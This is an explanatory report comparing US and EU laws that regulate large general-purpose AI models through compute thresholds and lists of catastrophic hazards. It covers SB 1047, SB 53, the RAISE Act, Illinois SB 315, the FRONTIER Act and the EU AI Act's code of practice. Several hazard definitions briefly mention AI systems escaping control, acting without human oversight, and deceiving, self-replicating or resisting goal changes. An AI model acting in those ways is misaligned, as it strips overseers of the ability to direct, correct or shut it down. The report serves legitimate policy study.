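# AI laws that cover only large general models and regulate catastrophic hazards

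## How a two-stage rule works

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written a handful of laws for the most powerful artificial intelligence models, and most of these laws work in two stages. First, a law covers a model only if its developer used more than a stated amount of computation to train it, and usually only if the model can do many kinds of work. Second, the law lists a few catastrophes, such as a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or a system that escapes human control, and ties the developer's duties to them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this type. The European Union has one inside its much broader AI Act, and members of the US Congress have drafted federal versions.

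Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 essay defending the design, calls it a "two-stage regulatory system", shortened here to "two-stage rule". The first stage is the scope test, the conditions that decide whether the law covers a model or developer. The second is the hazard test, the list of harms, with their minimum size, that determines what the duties require or when they apply. In the essay's version, developers test every model above the size threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government restricts only those that fail. The actual laws are looser, and several don't restrict any models.

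### Training compute

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one calculation on the kind of number that computers use for decimals. The American texts also count whole-number operations, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to whole numbers.

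The count is the total number of operations, not the number per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that rate. The same chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the American laws. Developers reach that total by running tens of thousands of faster chips in parallel for months.

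For a language model, a developer can work out the figure before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and roughly four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

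Two cases show where the legal lines fall:

- A model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens (17 trillion) takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts it just over the EU's line of 10^25.
- A model with 10^12 parameters and the same tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American line.

Both would be awkward cases in practice, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. A reported 1.02 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 0.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25. The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. If the architecture does not fit the formula, developers can instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission's example is an image generator that took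 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations a second and half utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the American threshold.

Lawmakers have to choose which computation counts toward the total, and opinions differ. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on broad data. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, usually adds around one per cent, and so many downstream companies do it that constantly re-measuring the total would be a burden. Most legislators have nevertheless included fine-tuning. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's current law, cover any later fine-tuning by the developer. The EU counts it too, and the Commission adds the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, including samples it discards. Computation used to run a finished model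 is not counted. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the EU Act, the 2023 American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them mentions it.

### The scope test

Laws usually set other conditions besides compute. SB 53 applies to a "foundation model", which it defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Both terms describe general models, typically the ones behind chat assistants. A specialised model serves one domain, such as protein design or weather forecasting.

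Whether a model is general can matter more than its size. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But the Commission's examples exclude a chess model, a weather model and a speech-transcription model trained with ten times that amount, provided each can do only its narrow job. The transcription model meets the rough guide because it produces text, but it is still excluded because it does nothing else well.

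Some scope tests also include a financial threshold. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not require a model to be general-purpose, but it covered a newly trained model only if the training cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

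How a developer releases a model matters less at this stage. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), which anyone can then download, run and modify. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and customers send it requests. In California and the EU, a model above the compute line stays in scope even if the developer publishes its weights, though doing so gives copies to people who had no part in the original training.

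A two-stage rule starts with size because a developer knows the size of a training run in advance, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Dangerous abilities can be found only by testing the model, which is slow and expensive. Heim and Koessler therefore treat compute as an "initial filter" and base the choice of safeguards on later tests. They point to similar filters elsewhere, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires systemic risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, whatever those platforms carry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate roles that the others cannot fill.

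The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by breadth and partly by danger, such as the ability to help non-experts make weapons (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce. Until those were ready, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but SB 1047 had already used the figure. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*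 points out that the threshold in SB 53, which came later, mirrors the order's. A federal bill of July 2026 also uses the figure (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, a gap equal to about twenty months of growth in training compute at the pace since 2010. Heim and Koessler put that pace at about fourfold a year.

### The hazard test

The hazard test in SB 53, for example, covers "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's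 control.

Legislators have put such lists to three uses.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and which safeguards follow. When it releases a new model, it must summarise the results of its assessment. The assessment has to cover the risks listed in the statute, which include weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Developers define their own thresholds, since the statute sets none, and they are legally bound by what they have published.

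**Forbidding a release.** SB 1047 would have gone further by barring a developer from making a covered model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused in ways the bill lists. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's Attorney General could have contested that judgement later. The FRONTIER Act gives a similar power to a cabinet secretary, who could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk but would have to justify the order if the developer sought a hearing, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

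SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and some smaller events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The minimum size of harm has very different effects in assessments, reporting duties and prohibitions. It has little effect on an assessment, because no laboratory test yields a number of deaths. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help to kill fifty people with a pathogen runs much the same experiments as one who is worried about five. In a reporting duty, it can decide whether an actual event counts. Its effect on a prohibition falls somewhere in between, because the prohibition depends on a forecast of both the likelihood and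 the scale of a harm that has not yet happened.

### What the rule does with each kind of model

Put size on one axis and danger on the other, and a two-stage rule treats models as follows.

| | Could cause a listed catastrophe | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Large general model** | Covered. The developer must assess the hazard and, depending on the law, report incidents or hold the model back. | Covered. The developer pays for assessment and disclosure, finds no serious hazard and releases the model. |
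| **Small model** | Not covered. The developer need not look for the hazard or report an incident. | Not covered. The developer has no duties under the rule. |

Where the law requires a general model, a large specialised one belongs in the bottom row with the small ones.

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the rule works as its drafters intended. The other two cells are errors, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that both occur, since some high-compute models pose little concern and some low-compute models could be dangerous. Lowering the compute threshold moves more harmless models into the top-right cell, while raising it leaves more dangerous ones in the bottom-left. An unnecessary assessment wastes money and staff time, whereas a missed hazard could in the worst case lead to the catastrophe the law was written to prevent. But small models vastly outnumber large ones, so a rule that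 covered them all would lead to many times more unnecessary assessments.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. For now, the act encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models.

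Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, selects models by their cyber capabilities rather than by size. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process that identifies these "covered frontier models" for a review that companies may decline. A small model with strong hacking abilities could in principle qualify, but only if someone tested it first.

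No cell of the table covers harms of an unlisted kind, because the columns sort models only by the listed catastrophes. A large model that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or marks down job applicants by race, does not meet SB 53's hazard test, however many people it affects. SB 1047 was slightly broader because it also covered other grave harms, but only those comparable in severity to the listed ones. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds suit such problems poorly and that these problems need other remedies. The AI Act already provides some, with separate rules for AI in hiring and education that depend on what a system is used for and apply at any size.

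## What the American laws and bills say

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Three states have since enacted a less strict version, starting with California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, uses much of the states' wording but would add a power to suspend a model and override large parts of the state laws.

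### SB 1047: reasonable care and a ban on dangerous releases

SB 1047 combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Under the text in AGORA, the developer would have estimated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute figure every year, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. Once cheaper chips brought the cost of 10^26 operations below $100 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that much compute. A separate clause would have covered very large fine-tuning runs.

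The bill's hazard test was its definition of "critical harm", which had four parts:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model either carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
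- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The catch-all clause at the end kept the list open to disasters that the drafters had not foreseen. It also left developers less certain about what to test for, as did the lack of a number for "mass casualties" in the definitions. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from a combination of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

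Before training a model, a developer under SB 1047 had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies held by others.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

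The bill's requirements rested on a duty of reasonable care, a standard from negligence law under which a developer must take the precautions that a sensible developer would take in its position. The bill listed four considerations for judging this, none of them conclusive: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk. Common industry practice would have counted as evidence, but a developer could have matched its rivals and still been found careless.

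From 2026 an independent auditor would have examined the developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. The bill also covered operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as networked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Operators would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computation to train a covered model, ask about the purpose, and be able to cut the customer off. None of the later texts places a similar duty on cloud companies.

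The Attorney General could have sued for damages and for court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

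### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, carried a new bill, SB 53, to put the group's recommendations into law. In its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group.

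SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but changed other parts of the scope test. It applies only to foundation models, so a protein-design model falls outside it at any size. It also replaced the $100 million training-cost test with a revenue test. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anyone else who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A company that has raised billions from investors but sells little therefore falls into the lighter tier under SB 53, although its expensive training run would have triggered every duty under SB 1047.

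The hazard test became a closed list, with no clause for comparable harms. It covers only SB 53's three kinds of conduct: help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, and escape from control. The text in AGORA also limits the crimes to murder, assault, extortion and theft.

SB 53 covers a cyberattack on any target, while SB 1047 was limited to attacks on critical infrastructure. But SB 53 counts an attack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a criminal group carried out itself, after taking expert advice from a model, would therefore fall outside the cyber entry, even if it caused billions of dollars in damage. SB 1047 would have covered that attack through its reference to precise instructions, provided the target was critical infrastructure.

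SB 53 also differs from SB 1047 in how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is clearer than SB 1047's "mass casualties", and its $1 billion threshold for property damage is twice as high. SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, while SB 1047 also counted harm from a series of cyberattacks.

SB 53 excludes three things from its definition of catastrophic risk. The first is information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a dangerous passage from a textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival chatbot, because that is also a foundation model. SB 1047's exclusion was broader and allowed any source except a covered model, including a smaller chatbot. The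 second exclusion is lawful activity by the federal government, and the third is harm from a combination of software to which the frontier model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage under SB 53.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or silence or punish safety staff who raise concerns.

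A large developer must also publish its "frontier AI framework" and summarise its risk assessments at each release. The framework has to cover ten topics, among them the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer has two further duties:

- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
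- It must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

The main change from SB 1047 is that large developers set their own standard under SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, and a court could have decided that a company's precautions fell short. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

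Suppose two large developers, one cautious and one lax, test how much their models help with biological weapons. The cautious company promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help. The lax company promises to withhold a model only if it outperforms expert virologists. Each then releases a model that gives novices substantial help but falls short of the experts. The cautious company has broken SB 53 because it broke its own rule, while the lax company has complied. The cautious company could have avoided the violation by loosening its framework before the release, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

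That gives companies a reason to promise little. But the promises are public, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare them, and a false statement about compliance is itself a violation. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was uneven. For those companies, SB 53 mainly turned a voluntary promise into one that the Attorney General can enforce. The older idea of due care appears in the findings, which say that collective safety will depend partly on it, but no operative section of the act requires it. The act leaves other laws in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence.

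The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section.

Some of this leniency was added after the committee had passed an earlier version of the bill by ten votes to none. The committee's analysis lists these concessions to opponents. The changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes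 to the legislature. It must favour definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

### New York and Illinois

New York amended its law to be almost the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, having already agreed changes with the legislature. In a memorandum, she complained that the act would place broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 answer her concerns by aligning the act with California's. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

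New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53. It repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has the same compute threshold, revenue threshold, three kinds of catastrophic conduct and three exclusions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The statutory requirements are almost identical, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and California's text lacks those words.

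New York's law differs from SB 53 mainly in enforcement. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the 72 hours start when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers face penalties for breaking these duties.

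A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held developer's statement must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives these statements, and large developers share its costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the office can also make rules. Its officials could therefore add detail that California's legislature left to the companies. New York's law is narrower than California's in other respects. It exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, and it has no section on whistleblowers.

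Illinois's SB 315 requires the audits that California had dropped. It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the rest as the same "core regulatory template".

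The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

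These audits would have made more difference under SB 1047. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, which largely means publishing a framework on the required topics and following it. An auditor who thought a company's danger thresholds were far too high would have no grounds to report a violation. But the audits do address a weakness of California's SB 53, which lets outsiders read a developer's promises but gives them little way of knowing whether it keeps them.

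Most of Illinois's other terms follow New York's, including the 72-hour deadline and the penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Unlike New York, Illinois protects whistleblowers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish frameworks. The delay should matter little, since any company above the revenue line that does business in California must already have a framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

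### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members of the House. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of a larger framework, the Great American AI Act. A draft of the larger act appeared in June, and *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) found that its provisions on frontier models closely followed the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and in September 2026 LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

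The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same definition of a frontier model as the states but sorts developers into three tiers instead of two. It counts spending on AI development as well as revenue, and measures both over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report for each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
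| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework; have an annual compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers companies that SB 53's revenue threshold excludes. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under California's SB 53. The bottom tier also carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

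The bill's hazard list is close to that of California's SB 53, but it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to help with CBRN weapons. This would cover much of the human-run hacking that SB 53 leaves out. The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". The minimum harm and the exclusions are the same.

The states leave the content of a framework to the company, but under the FRONTIER Act an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. For the very large developers, the bill would also bring back an outside judgement on whether the precautions are good enough. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, would assess each of these developers at least every six months. It would check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected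 benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

This differs from SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable risk". The definition sets no limit on risk, so a very dangerous model could qualify if it were useful enough. If an assessor reads the definition as a comparison of expected values, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster counts as a loss of $1 billion, and a model expected to bring more than $1 billion in benefits would pass. An unfavourable assessment also does not stop a release. The company must reply within 14 days, explaining what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the assessor then gives an opinion on the reply. The bill's penalties cover failing to hire the organisation, give it access or answer it, but not refusing to follow its advice, although the Under Secretary's rules must say when corrective action becomes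 mandatory.

The power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce. It applies to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and covers development and internal use as well as release. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of the kind on the hazard list. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
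2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
4. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for more than six weeks without going before a judge. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Orders would normally also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful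 violation could carry up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to hold back a dangerous model without waiting for the state, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the developer release it unless the Secretary intervenes. The release of a dangerous model therefore depends on what the Secretary knows. A verification organisation must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire such an organisation. For other developers, the Commerce Department would rely on incident reports and the developers' own assessments.

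The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models.

### What federal law would displace

The federal FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. On these subjects, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws already in force, but the sponsors plainly intend it to. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets.

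States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over their own purchases of AI. Whistleblower protection also appears to fall outside the three subjects, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. A ban on release like SB 1047's does not clearly fall within any of the three subjects either. The bill would stop a state from requiring an audit or a certificate before release, but it does not address as directly a state ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. A court would probably have to decide whether states could still enact one.

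The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers more models than the bill's own duties do. Those duties start at 10^26 operations, but the clause refers to "an AI model" of any size and defines a developer as any company that builds or owns one. If a small model proved able to help with a biological weapon, the bill would place no duties on its developer and would also bar states from requiring that developer to publish its tests, undergo an audit or report incidents. SB 53's findings left room for further state legislation on smaller models, which the clause would prevent on at least these three subjects.

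The state laws already contain a milder way than preemption to avoid duplicating federal rules. California and New York can each accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, although New York would still require copies. Illinois goes further, treating compliance with an approved federal law as compliance with its whole act if the federal law requires comparable audits. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reports and annual audits look close to what Illinois would require. Under these state provisions, unlike under preemption, a state's duties return if the federal ones weaken.

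The five texts compare as follows. "Large" developers are those above each text's own financial line.

| Text and status | Scope test | Hazard test | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (California), vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost; no generality test | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from listed causes; mass casualties from CBRN weapons; other harms of comparable gravity | Take reasonable care; hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk; be able to shut down; annual audit | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
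| **SB 53** (California), in force since January 2026 | General model over 10^26 operations; large developers have over $500 million in annual revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of three listed kinds | All: release report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a framework | $1 million (large developers only) |
| **RAISE Act** (New York), in force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, an ownership statement and no whistleblower section | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) |
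| **SB 315** (Illinois), in force from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, an ownership statement and an annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) |
| **FRONTIER Act** (federal), pending in September 2026 | General model over 10^26 operations; higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | All: release report, incident reports within 72 hours, obey emergency orders. Large: framework, audit, registration. Very large: independent verification | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order |

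## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice say

The European Union's two-stage rule starts at a compute threshold one-tenth of the American one, and its hazard test is not limited to a fixed list of catastrophes. The AI Act states developers' duties briefly, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Most leading Western developers have signed the code, but Meta has not.

### Which models have systemic risk

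EU law calls its top tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains.

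The Commission can also designate a general model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. California's SB 53 gives no state official a comparable power.

Because the definition changes over time, a fixed threshold can stop matching it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter raised this problem in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, or at least to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend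 the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, but the figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

### Article 55 and the code

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some paperwork duties, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the online guide *EU AI Act* summarises as follows:

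- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- ensure cybersecurity.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The second duty goes further than SB 53, which doesn't separately require a developer to reduce risk. The Act also defines systemic risk broadly, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

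Article 55 does not specify how a provider should do this. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way in ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. However, the code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

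### The framework and the four specified risks

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit risk throughout a model's life. The framework must include the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need at each risk level, and an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year.

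California requires much the same framework from large developers, but the code also requires it to be "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A company that only copied its competitors could therefore fall short.

The signatory then identifies the risks that its model poses. It must always include the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4:

- CBRN risks come from enabling attacks or accidents. They include significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm such actors could do.
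- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.
- Cyber offence covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model might contribute by automating the search for software flaws or the attacks themselves.
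- Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically, by aiming persuasion, deception or personalised messages at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

The first three are similar to the entries on California's list but broader. The CBRN entry includes accidents. The cyber entry has no condition about human oversight, so it covers attacks run by people, which SB 53 leaves out.

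### The duty to look for other risks

Signatories must also consider risks beyond those four. Appendix 1.1 names five broad types of risk: to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, sexual images made without consent, and harm to privacy, public mental health and the environment. Each signatory uses these types to compile a list of risks its model could pose. It must consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

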